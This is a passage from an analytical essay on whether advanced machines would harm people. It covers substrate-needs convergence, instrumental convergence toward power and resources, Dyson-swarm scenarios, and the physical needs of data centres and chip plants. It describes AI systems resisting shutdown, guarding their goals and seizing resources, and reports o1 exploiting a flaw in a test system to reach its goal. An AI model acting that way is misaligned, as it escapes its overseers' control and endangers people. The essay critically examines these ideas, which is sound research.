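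Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem does not prevent engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, or from refusing to run programs they cannot check. Landry argues that the theorem's limit effectively applies to a learning machine, because nobody can know in advance what it will learn. This argument would be decisive only if the machine had to adopt everything it learned without checking it.

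The discussion under Petillo's post also produced a compact formula for the dispute:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here y is the AI's effect on the world, with positive values being good, and x is its capability. The exponent a describes how fast the power of the control system grows with capability, and b describes how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If a is 2 and b is 3, an AI with a capability of 2 has an effect of 4 − 8 = −4. If the exponents are swapped, the effect is +4. The theory's defenders therefore have to show that b is larger than a. The formula itself gives no reason to believe this, and nobody has measured either exponent for a self-sufficient machine industry.

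### Whether small errors add up

One commenter on Petillo's post accepted that some error is inevitable but saw no reason why errors should accumulate until the whole system fails. People run complicated systems with very low failure rates by not pushing equipment to its limits and by installing backups, so that errors cancel out. Since designing such protections takes intelligence, the commenter expected a superintelligence to be better at designing them.

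Petillo replied that a superintelligence would manage the course of world events, a much larger task than any engineers have taken on, and would not depend on the living world as engineers do. Ellen agreed that backups work well in aviation but pointed out that the software in an aircraft does not constantly rewrite itself. Another defender of the theory cited the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Boeing and its regulator had supposedly tightened their controls after two earlier crashes, but workers still failed to fit the bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

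The Boeing case supports both sides. Many small lapses did combine into a dangerous failure that the controls should have prevented. But nobody died, and the regulator grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. Aviation has become very safe by learning from accidents in this way, but people couldn't learn from an accident that caused human extinction.

Airlines also have a strong incentive to remove errors, because an airline whose planes crash loses customers and may lose its licence. A self-sufficient machine industry might have no such incentive to fix errors that harmed only people. This is a better reason to expect errors to accumulate than the general claim that complicated systems are hard to predict. But it applies only to errors of that kind, and designers could try to supply the missing incentive by making machinery shut down when it harms people.

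One critic proposed a hundred layers of defence, with the working layers replacing any that failed. If ten independent checks each miss a tenth of the dangerous changes, only one dangerous change in ten billion gets past them all. But if the checks all share a blind spot covering 1 per cent of those changes, at least 1 per cent will get through, no matter how many checks there are. The value of the layers therefore depends on how differently they work, which engineers would have to test because neither side can settle it by reasoning about control in general. Landry's side also objects that every new layer is more machinery to control.

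### How long it would take

The theory would matter much less if the process took a billion years. A commenter on Petillo's post suspected that any proof relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would fail sooner only if it were incompetent at monitoring itself. Petillo answered that the theory does not assume infinite time, and that better monitoring cannot help with an impossible task. The point about monitoring assumes that step five is true.

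Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen also gives a limit of hundreds of years, but admits that he has not calculated the rate. He reports that Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg meant to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions.

Ellen expects machines to evolve faster than living things because they would begin with abilities learned from people, would not have to rely on random mutations, and could pass improvements directly to existing machines instead of waiting for a new generation. He was responding to a calculation by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That many generations would take about two years if each were a daily software update,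 or 3,840 years if each were the life of a server, say five years.

So Ellen is right that selection among machines could be quick, at least for software. He also argues, against Yudkowsky, that no variant has a fixed advantage, because an advantage in one setting may be a handicap in another. But if advantages keep changing with circumstances, selection has a less steady direction, which makes it harder to defend his own theory that it must end in a planet without life.

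The only numerical trend he offers is the growth of energy use over the past thousand years. He writes that if this growth continued, waste heat would make Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The trend is not evidence about the speed of selection, and it would apply equally to an industry run by people. Lead melts at 327 °C, which is far too hot for ordinary chips, so machines would also have reason to stop this growth well before then.

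### From a hot furnace to a changed planet

Step seven has received less attention than step five, but it is at least as open to challenge. Making chips requires a furnace hotter than 1,400 °C, but not a hot planet. Furnace operators want to keep the heat inside because escaping heat wastes fuel. Chip plants already keep deadly chemicals in sealed equipment while people work nearby. The examples show only that people could not live inside the machinery.

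Ellen anticipates this objection and accepts that machines can measure temperature and pressure and control them locally. But he calls these examples misleading because hardware would also need innumerable other conditions, most of which no control system could regulate. Human bodies need highly specific conditions too, so he expects very little overlap between what hardware needs and what humans need.

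This argument has some force. If machine industry altered 20 independent features of the environment, and each had a 90 per cent chance of staying within the range that people can survive, the chance that all 20 would do so is about 12 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the machines would alter all 20 across the whole planet. Ellen's answer does not identify the features or explain why machines could not create the right conditions indoors. In a footnote to his later essay, he concedes that mines, refineries, chip-making cleanrooms and server racks may already be close to ideal for hardware.

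The theory therefore needs some process that turns local conditions into global ones. The simplest is growth in the number of sites. Even a well-sealed plant leaks a little and takes up land, and a million plants leak and take up a million times as much. Selection could make this worse if plants that used fewer resources for containment could build more plants. Machines might also benefit from changing the outdoor environment. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, for example, so equipment spread across a continent might need fewer repairs if the air were drier or contained less oxygen. It is unclear whether this benefit could ever justify altering an entire atmosphere.

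If hardware is as tough as Ellen claims, machines would have less need to change the conditions they find, but they would also suffer less from their own pollution and have less reason to clean it up. Cyanobacteria produced an oxygen-rich atmosphere without needing one. Machines could likewise change Earth in ways they do not need, and the danger would then come mainly from the damage they could tolerate. This version of step seven is easier to defend than the claim that machines need a planet on which people cannot live.

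The argument still doesn't imply that every person would die. Petillo considers whether machines would stop short of the last pockets of life once there was little left to gain from them. He replies that the sceptic has to explain why any part of the biosphere would remain off limits forever. But the claim that nothing will survive anywhere is the more ambitious one, so the burden of proof falls on those who make it. Living species do not spread everywhere they could reach, because some places are not worth the effort. The machines might also leave Earth, though Ellen dismisses this as an irrelevant edge case because he thinks they would keep using the planet's resources.

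### If the argument is plausible but not proven

Without a proof of step five, the theory does not show that a safe, self-sufficient machine industry is impossible, but it does give a credible account of how such an industry could become lethal without any machine intending harm. Good goals at the start would therefore not be enough to make people safe. Someone or something would have to check and correct the industry's physical side effects for as long as the industry existed. The theory also gives a reason to expect the one-way harm that the separation thesis has to rule out.

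Some of Petillo's critics think an aligned superintelligence would deal with the problem itself. It could read the argument, conclude that it was becoming dangerous and shut down. Petillo answers that this might work in a laboratory but could come too late once the system had spread across the world, because the parts that were hardest to switch off would keep running. The superintelligence could also avoid the danger from the start by refusing to automate an essential step in its own supply chain, so that it always needed people.

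Petillo replies that someone else would build a machine without the restriction, and it would overtake the restricted one. He may be right, but his argument implies that competition between developers would make safe machines hard to protect from reckless rivals, whereas the original theory holds that no safe machine is possible. Governments could forbid anyone to automate the whole chain, from mine to finished chip. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, but no limit on what control can achieve in principle would rule it out.

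## The argument that machines would take Earth's resources anyway

The theory of substrate-needs convergence concerns machines that drift from their original goals. An older argument applies even to machines whose goals never change. Its defenders agree that machines and people need different things, but energy and matter are useful for almost any purpose, and everything people live on consists of them. A machine with no use for wheat could still use the sunlight that falls on a wheat field.

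The best-known defenders of this argument are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky summarises it by saying that the AI need not hate people to kill them, because it can have another use for their atoms.

### Different goals, same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In the published version, Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. More computing power would help it win, and it could not win while switched off. He warned that without special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown and acquire resources with no regard for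 anyone's safety.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects many intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as survival and more resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals. He calls this instrumental convergence. Even a machine that cared only about one planet would have a reason to mine others, because it could use the material to defend its planet or to build computers that worked out how best to run it. Bostrom adds that people would certainly be physical resources to a superintelligence and might also be threats. One reason they might be threats, according to Soares, is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it.

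### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent act in all of them at once. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and a resource can be energy, material or even a technology. The agent gives each region a score for the state it ends up in and chooses the plan with the highest total:

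U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Here U is the total, n is the number of regions and U₁ is the score for the first region. Suppose people live in the first region. The agent is indifferent to that region if U₁ is the same whatever happens there. An indifferent agent may still not leave the region alone, because it can raise the other scores by taking resources from the region and using them elsewhere.

The model relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch in the human region would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of its best plans take resources from that region.

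Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can score 100 points elsewhere without using the human region's resources and 103 by using them. An agent indifferent to the human region would use them. An agent that cares slightly about the region would too, if the best and worst outcomes there differ by only 2 points in its scoring, because the 3 points gained elsewhere outweigh any loss. If those outcomes differ by 5 points, the proof no longer applies and the agent might leave people alone.

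An agent can take resources from a region without ruining it. For example, a single solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy the theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore add a toy example in which the agent takes almost everything in the region. Each region is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. It can burn any cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

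Suppose there are six 0s outside the human region and four cells inside it. If the agent leaves the human cells alone, it has to burn three of the six 0s to convert the other three. If it burns the four human cells first, it can convert four of the six, then burn one of the remaining two to convert the other, ending up with five 1s instead of three.

An agent that cares about the human region also interferes with it. It turns cells there into 1s, or burns them when the energy is worth more elsewhere. People in the region would be at the mercy of an agent that has firm preferences about the region and no interest in theirs. The agent's concern for the region protects them only if it values something close to what they value.

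The proofs assume an agent that maximises a single score and always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming that it knows everything. They treat other agents only as predictable parts of its surroundings. The human region's resources must also be worth the effort of taking them, including the effort of overcoming resistance, and the agent must still have some use for them. One region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources, so the model covers only deliberate taking and leaves out harms such as pollution from machines next door.

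Within these limits, the model confirms that a machine that can use both Earth and space has no reason to leave Earth alone just because space has more resources.

### Whether useful means pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would be useful for many goals. He denies that this shows agents would pursue power, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

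The model can represent such scruples. A person who refuses to rob a bank is like an agent whose score for the region would fall by more than it could gain from the resources it took. The disagreement is about how likely a machine is to have scruples that strong.

Thorstad describes two ways a machine could be dangerous enough. It could give far too little weight to the harm it does to people, or value something else so much that a normal concern for people would not outweigh it. He thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect either. Many of the known cases in which an AI learned the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and then began collecting keys instead. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

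That refusal is weak evidence that a much more capable system would avoid every monstrous plan when acting by itself. It shows only that the model can recognise such a plan when someone describes it. Still, Thorstad is right that resources being useful does not establish how far a machine would go to get them.

He also examines a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues that is based on counting possible goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room with three other final states to choose from. If each of the four is equally likely to be the state it values most, it has a reason to enter the room in three cases out of four. In this sense, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

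Thorstad replies that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the options. If shutdown led to a hundred harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most goals favour counting sheep for ever. A sensible agent would presumably treat those states as much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. This is a good objection to predictions based on random goals, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about a machine that has a use for more energy and places no value on people.

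### The biosphere as fuel

Plants and animals contain energy that a machine could burn. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite rough figures: a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about 100 million joules on average. Burning them would provide as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Soares has elsewhere given the same ten-to-one ratio, but said that he was working from memory and had not done the calculation for years.

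Earth has about 150 trillion square metres of land, so the biosphere on land holds around 1.5 × 10²² joules of usable fuel. That would power the present human economy for about 25 years, but the Sun gives off as much in about 40 millionths of a second. The biosphere would therefore matter as fuel mainly to machines that had not yet built much in space.

Soares suggests that even a brief boost could be valuable, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach and a machine that set out sooner could get to more of them. This is a reason to hurry only if the machine wants as many galaxies as possible. It is also unclear that burning forests would be the fastest way to grow, because machinery that cuts and dries timber could perhaps be building solar panels instead.

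### How much sunlight Earth needs

Machines could kill everything on Earth without touching it, by blocking its sunlight. A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical mass of solar collectors around the Sun that captures much of its output, and a complete one would leave Earth in the dark. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky asks whether the machines would leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

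The gap could be tiny. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, and at Earth's distance it covers a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres. Earth intercepts the light that would cross a disc as wide as the planet. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Here R is Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun. R divided by 2d is about 0.000021, and its square is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

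Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky argues only that a large fortune doesn't explain why its owner would spend any of it on someone else's goal. He adds that machines that did want people to live would not need a large solar system to support them. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing people's food takes far more.

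The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion assumes a gap just wide enough for Earth that follows it around the Sun. The machines might prefer to leave a permanent gap along all of Earth's orbit. A ring-shaped gap as wide as Earth would take up a share of the sphere equal to Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun. That is about 4 parts in 100,000, or roughly 94,000 times as much as the moving gap.

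Both calculations treat the Sun as a point of light, although it is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth. This makes little difference if the collectors orbit just inside Earth's orbit, but if they orbit at Mercury's distance, a ring-shaped gap sized for a point would leave less than 1 per cent of the Sun's face visible from Earth. A gap that left the whole face visible would take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. Machines could recover most of the lost energy by placing more collectors further out to catch the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth.

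Any gap that let sunlight reach Earth would also need upkeep. A collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every lap, so it would have to turn edge-on or time its crossings to avoid blocking the light. Collectors that broke down could drift into the gap, and machines that merely had nothing against people would have no reason to remove the broken ones.

Earth would darken well before the swarm was complete. If collectors inside Earth's orbit were spread evenly and blocked 10 per cent of the Sun's output, Earth would lose about 10 per cent of its sunlight. The change could come quickly if machines used the energy from each batch of collectors to build the next. If the swarm doubled every year, Earth would go from losing 1 per cent of its sunlight to losing nearly all of it in about seven years.

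The effect on temperature depends on where the swarm's waste heat goes. If the machines sent it away from Earth, a 10 per cent loss of sunlight would cool the planet by about 7 °C, which is comparable to the last ice age, and spreading ice would cool it further by reflecting more of the remaining light. If the heat radiated in all directions, much of the missing energy would still reach Earth as infrared. This would limit the cooling, but plants cannot live on infrared, so harvests would fail as the visible light disappeared.

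### Machines that care slightly

Sparing Earth would take so few of a machine's resources that it might do so even if it cared very little about people. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have both argued along these lines. A billionth of the resources the machine takes in would be twice what the moving gap requires, so a machine willing to give up that much for humanity's survival could easily maintain the gap.

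This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about Arnault. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that doesn't care about people would not spare them, and the reply is that it may care about them at least a little. People still keep horses they don't need for work, because some people like horses.

Soares answers that giving an AI even a little concern of the right kind is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. An AI with a faint liking for human conversation, for example, might satisfy it with simulated people, who need no farmland. Yudkowsky adds that a low price does not make a particular purchase likely. Arnault could afford about 2.2 billion purchases of $77 each, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could buy.

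But an AI is much more likely to care about people than about some arbitrary arrangement of matter, because people would have built it and today's language models learn largely from human writing. How likely it is to care about people depends on how training shapes its goals rather than on the size of the Sun.

A more serious difficulty is that while the machines' industry was still mostly on Earth, leaving farmland and minerals to people could mean giving up a large share of everything within reach. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies only once machines have the rest of the Sun's output. A machine willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would readily accept the gap in the swarm but would not make the earlier sacrifice.

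### Trade, and bargains at a distance

People might also try to buy sunlight by working for the machines, but as noted earlier, their pay might not cover what they need to live. Yudkowsky adds that the stronger side in a trade can sometimes gain more by taking what the weaker side lives on, as Europeans did when they took land from Native Americans.

By a rough calculation, people might find it hard to pay. Crops turn about 1 per cent of sunlight into plant matter, so the food for one 100-watt human body takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20 per cent of that sunlight would supply 2,000 watts of electricity. Each person would therefore have to do work worth more to the machines than the work a 2,000-watt machine could do.

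In the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. People who could still wreck power stations or withhold labour would reduce what the agent gained by force. Trade would therefore protect people most early on, when the machines would give up the most by leaving Earth alone, and would protect them less as the machines grew stronger.

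A stranger suggestion, often called acausal trade, is that a machine might spare people because of agents it will never meet. Under some theories of decision-making, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Bostrom notes that an AI that reasoned this way might adopt generous goals towards such agents, since that would be evidence that they were doing the same. If some of them cared about weaker civilisations, being generous to those agents might include sparing people. Bostrom also points out that a superintelligence might suspect it was in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. It might then spare people in case the simulation was a test of how it treated them.

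Even a remote chance of a reward could be enough. One chance in a million of gaining a thousandth of the Sun's output has an expected value of one billionth of that output, about twice what the machine would give up by leaving the moving gap. But other remote possibilities would favor other choices. The simulation might be a test of efficiency, or distant agents might want the machine to use Earth's sunlight for something else. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that the agents who would reward mercy are more numerous, or would offer more, than those who would reward something incompatible with it.

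### Machines that have had enough

The economist and blogger Noah Smith questions whether a superintelligence would keep wanting more. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he argues that a machine able to rewrite its goals could make itself perfectly satisfied with what it had, and would then have no use for endless energy or land. Smith suggests deliberately giving fairly capable AI this ability so that it could turn itself into a "harmless stoner". He also points out that as societies grow richer, people's spending shifts from goods to services. But the world's extraction of raw materials has roughly tripled since 1970, so growing richer has not yet led people to use less in total.

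Bostrom gives a reason why a machine might refuse to change its own goals. An agent judges such a change by the goals it has now. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that there will be fewer of them if it learns to be happy without them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that already wants different goals. Designers could perhaps make a machine want to be content from the start, but its safety would then come from their choosing its goals well rather than from its ability to edit them.

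According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Daniel Dewey of MIRI argued that even an AI that simply rewarded itself might keep acquiring energy and space so that nobody could interrupt it.

Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really were 32. It might never stop if each check removed a little more doubt and it had nothing better to do. But the benefit of each check would soon be tiny. If the chance of error began at one in a thousand and each check halved it, the chance would be about one in a trillion after 30 checks. Even a very slight concern for people could then outweigh the value of another check, and Bostrom limits the example to cases where further checking wouldn't set back anything else the machine values.

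Yudkowsky accepts that an easygoing machine is possible but doubts that developers would stop after building one. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would treat this as a failure and build another. He also argues that a lazy machine might build an energetic one to do its work, because that could take the least effort.

He cites a 2024 security test of an early version of OpenAI's o1 as a sign of where training is leading. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve secret text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to launch a new copy of the program and had that copy print the text. This shows persistence on a task with a clear end, but it is not evidence of a drive to acquire resources beyond what the task required. A company could profit from a machine that worked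 persistently on each job but pursued no goals between jobs.

However, Yudkowsky's argument requires only one superintelligence that wants Earth's sunlight. Even if a thousand others were content without it, that one could take the sunlight unless the others, or people, were able and willing to stop it.

### Zero concern and unlimited wants

These replies bear on two properties of a machine, which are how much it cares about people and how much it gains from having more. A simple inequality shows how they interact:

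w > V(R) − V(R − c)

R is the total resources the machine could have, and c is the part it would have to give up to spare people. V is the value it gets from a given amount of resources, and w is the value it places on people's survival. The right-hand side is the value the machine loses by sparing people, so it spares them if w is larger. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the effort of taking the resources, the gains from trade and any distant rewards.

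A machine that always wants more gives something up by sparing people, however rich it becomes, so it does not spare them if it has no concern for them. If it has some concern, the result depends on how much it has to give up, and the design of the swarm could decide the outcome. A machine that has all it wants loses nothing by sparing people, so even the slightest concern is enough. If it has no concern at all, it has no reason either to spare people or to harm them, and their survival depends on which of its equally good plans it happens to follow.

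The physical difference between machines and people affects this inequality mainly through c, which is how much machines give up by leaving Earth alone. If machines work best in space and can build everything from asteroids, c is small, and a faint concern for people might be enough to protect them. Machines give up much more if their industry depends on Earth's land, water and ores, and the same concern might then not save anyone.

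## What AI hardware needs today, and where that overlaps with human needs

How much machines would give up by leaving Earth alone depends on what they need. The separation thesis and the theory of substrate-needs convergence both start from the claim that machines and people need very different surroundings. The requirements of present-day hardware, which engineers have measured in detail, fit neither argument well. But this hardware is only a rough guide to what machines might need if they designed their own.

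### The climate of a data centre

A data centre houses servers, the computers that store data and run AI models. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which air or liquid has to carry away. The usual standard for the air entering the servers comes from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. ASHRAE (2015) gives two ranges for this air. Manufacturers design their equipment to function within the allowable range, but they advise staying within the recommended range for high reliability, low power consumption and full performance.

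According to ASHRAE Journal (2022), the recommended data center temperature was 20 to 25 °C in 2004 and widened to 18 to 27 °C in 2008. Most people would be comfortable anywhere in that range. The allowable range depends on the class of equipment, from 15 to 32 °C for the narrowest class to 5 to 45 °C for the widest, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*. The widest class exists largely so that operators can cool their servers with outdoor air instead of refrigeration.

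Some operators already run their servers warmer than recommended. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) cited a Facebook data centre at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft one in Dublin at 35 °C.

Chips can take much more heat. Many processors run normally until their own temperature reaches about 100 °C, and carmakers buy simpler chips that work in surroundings from −40 to 150 °C. Operators choose cooler air because fans work harder in warm air and parts tend to fail sooner. They also worry about causing an expensive outage or voiding the warranty on expensive equipment, according to *ASHRAE’s Groundbreaking Environmental Class Changes* (Beaty, 2011). The recommended range is therefore a compromise between costs and a poor guide to where hardware could survive.

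A simple equation connects the chip's limit to the temperature of whatever cools it:

T_coolant = T_chip − P × R

T_chip is the chip's maximum operating temperature, and P is its power in watts. R is its thermal resistance, which is how many degrees hotter than the coolant the chip must be for each watt of heat it sheds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T_chip is 90 °C and R is 0.16 °C per watt with air cooling. A 400-watt chip would then run 64 degrees hotter than the air, so the air could be as warm as 26 °C. A 425-watt chip would need air no warmer than 22 °C. If liquid cooling reduced R to 0.05, a 900-watt chip could use liquid as warm as 45 °C.

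Some computing equipment needs cool air, while other equipment can be cooled with warm water. Upsite Technologies' *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2021) describes a new class for densely packed servers, with a recommended maximum air temperature of 22 °C and an allowable maximum of 25 °C. It also describes liquid-cooled equipment that accepts water at around 40 °C, though few designs could run consistently above 45 °C. Liquid cooling can therefore replace colder air, which weakens the case for moving computers to the poles, the scenario Svedic imagined.

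Humidity matters because moisture helps polluting gases corrode metal. Operators can test their air by leaving small strips of silver and copper in the room for a month. ASHRAE allows relative humidity of up to 70 per cent if the corrosion is less than 20 nanometres deep on the silver and 30 on the copper, and advises 50 per cent or less if it is deeper. Some of these gases, such as hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide, also damage lungs, so servers and people both benefit from clean air. But a data centre can filter its own air even if the air outside is polluted.

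### A data centre without oxygen

Oxygen is one thing that people need and servers are better off without. In 2018, for Project Natick, Microsoft engineers lowered a steel cylinder the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 36 metres down. It held 864 servers in dry nitrogen with almost no oxygen, and seawater carried away their heat. Nobody opened it for just over two years. Microsoft also ran 135 servers in an ordinary data centre on land for comparison.

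DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 6 of 855 submerged servers failed (0.7 per cent), compared with 8 of 135 on land (5.9 per cent). This matches Microsoft's claim that the failure rate under water was one-eighth of the rate on land. Hellard's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* gives a different underwater count, with eight failures among 864 servers.

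The exact ratio is uncertain because so few servers failed, and the 95 per cent confidence interval from DCD's figures runs from about 3 to 24. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If location had no effect, fewer than one in 5,000 such trials would have at least eight of the 14 failures among the land servers.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Microsoft's team mainly suspected the nitrogen and the absence of people, who bump into equipment when they replace broken parts. The submerged servers were also kept drier and at a steadier temperature. The trial changed all these conditions at once, so it could not show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, Microsoft would have needed more groups on land, such as servers in nitrogen that technicians still visited and servers in ordinary air that nobody touched.

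Microsoft did not turn the experiment into a business. The head of its cloud operations told DCD that Natick had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. The company said it would keep using the project for research. Experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the approach had never been feasible for businesses. One drawback is that technicians cannot easily repair or upgrade a sealed cylinder. Microsoft planned to switch off servers that failed and replace the whole set about every five years.

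Natick is good evidence that hardware can run without breathable air, and some evidence that it lasts longer that way. But it is poor evidence that machines would have reason to change the atmosphere, because sealing the equipment is a much easier way to protect it. A container the size of Natick's holds less than 100 kilograms of nitrogen at normal pressure, whereas the atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen.

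### Inside a chip factory

Making chips requires far harsher conditions than running them, which is why Ellen used molten silicon as an example of incompatible needs. Manufacturers melt the silicon in a sealed chamber filled with argon, slowly pull a single large crystal from the melt, and saw it into thin discs called wafers. At the chip factory, furnaces heat the wafers to roughly 800 to 1,200 °C, and other machines add and etch layers in a near vacuum.

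Some of these machines use silane, a gas that can catch fire on contact with air, or arsine, which is so poisonous that the US limits workplace exposure to 0.05 parts per million. Pipes carry the gases from ventilated cabinets to the machines, and valves close automatically if sensors detect a leak.

The room around the machines, by contrast, is usually at about 21 °C and 45 per cent humidity, with breathable air much cleaner than the air outdoors. The strictest international standard for clean rooms allows only ten particles of at least 0.1 micrometres per cubic metre of air, whereas the same volume of ordinary room air contains many millions. Fans keep the pressure slightly higher than outside to keep dust out. Staff wear hooded suits mainly to protect the wafers from their skin and hair.

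A chip factory without staff could run at a different temperature, but it would have to hold that temperature as carefully as a staffed factory does. A wafer 300 millimetres wide expands by nearly 800 nanometres if it warms by one degree, and the smallest features on a modern chip are only tens of nanometres across.

The enclosures sometimes fail. Chip makers' underground tanks leaked solvents into the groundwater of Silicon Valley, and the county at its centre has more sites on the federal list of priority toxic clean-ups than any other in the United States. People discovered the leaks and forced the companies to act because people drank the water, but the factories could have gone on making chips despite the contamination. This supports the more modest version of substrate-needs convergence, in which the danger comes from pollution that machines can tolerate.

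Chip factories also compete with people for water. They rinse wafers repeatedly in ultrapure water, which they usually make by purifying the local supply. The largest plants use tens of millions of litres a day. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland, while chip factories had to use less water but kept running.

### The requirements side by side

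The figures below are typical of equipment in use today. The data centre figures describe the air or liquid reaching the servers, not the temperature inside the chips.

| | Running data centre | Chip factory | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air at 18–27 °C recommended, 5–45 °C allowable for the hardiest class; cooling water up to about 45 °C | About 21 °C in clean rooms; 800 °C to over 1,400 °C inside furnaces | Core at about 37 °C; air at roughly 18–27 °C in ordinary clothes |
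| Humidity | Up to 70% in clean air, 50% in polluted air | About 45%, with little variation | Wide range in mild weather; high humidity is dangerous in heat |
| Pressure | Normal air pressure, up to about 3,000 metres above sea level | Slightly above outdoor pressure in clean rooms; near vacuum in many machines | Permanent settlement up to about 5,100 metres, at roughly half of sea-level pressure |
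| Oxygen | None; it promotes corrosion | Small amounts for some processes, plus air for staff | About 550 litres a day |
| Water | From almost none to about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling | Up to tens of millions of litres a day | 2–3 litres a day in food and drink; about 20 for basic household needs |
| Energy | 100 megawatts or more of electricity for a large AI site | Around 100 megawatts for a large plant | About 100 watts, as food |
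| Land | About 1 km² for a large site; about 10 km² of solar farm for each 100 megawatts | Often 1 km² or more, plus land for power | About 0.6 hectares of farmland, including pasture |
| Harmful contaminants | Dust, salt and corrosive gases | Tiny particles and traces of metals or vapours | Smoke, germs and many industrial gases |

Air-cooled servers have a lower altitude limit than people, because thin air carries away less heat. Some of the overlap with human needs comes from the same problem, since the human body also has to lose the heat it produces. According to ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, blood flow to the skin can increase 15-fold in extreme heat. When the air is nearly as warm as the skin, the body depends on evaporating sweat, as many data centres depend on evaporating water.

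AI hardware differs most clearly from humans in needing neither oxygen nor food. A data centre could operate in a sealed tank of nitrogen, where a person would lose consciousness within seconds. A person can live on a farm with no electricity, but a server couldn't run there. However, producing food and generating electricity both take land, and often water.

### Competition for electricity and grid connections

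The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres, including many that have little to do with AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity. It averages about 55 billion watts, or one-fifteenth of the energy that all human bodies get from food.

Data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17 per cent that year. If it kept growing at that rate, in about 26 years it would equal the whole world's electricity use today. One year's growth is not a reliable basis for a 26-year forecast, but the calculation shows why data centres' small share today offers only limited reassurance about machines that could keep building more of themselves.

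Data centres already use a large share of the electricity in some places. In Ireland, they took 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. By then, the national grid operator had largely stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed more connections, on condition that large new sites provide generators or batteries able to match their demand.

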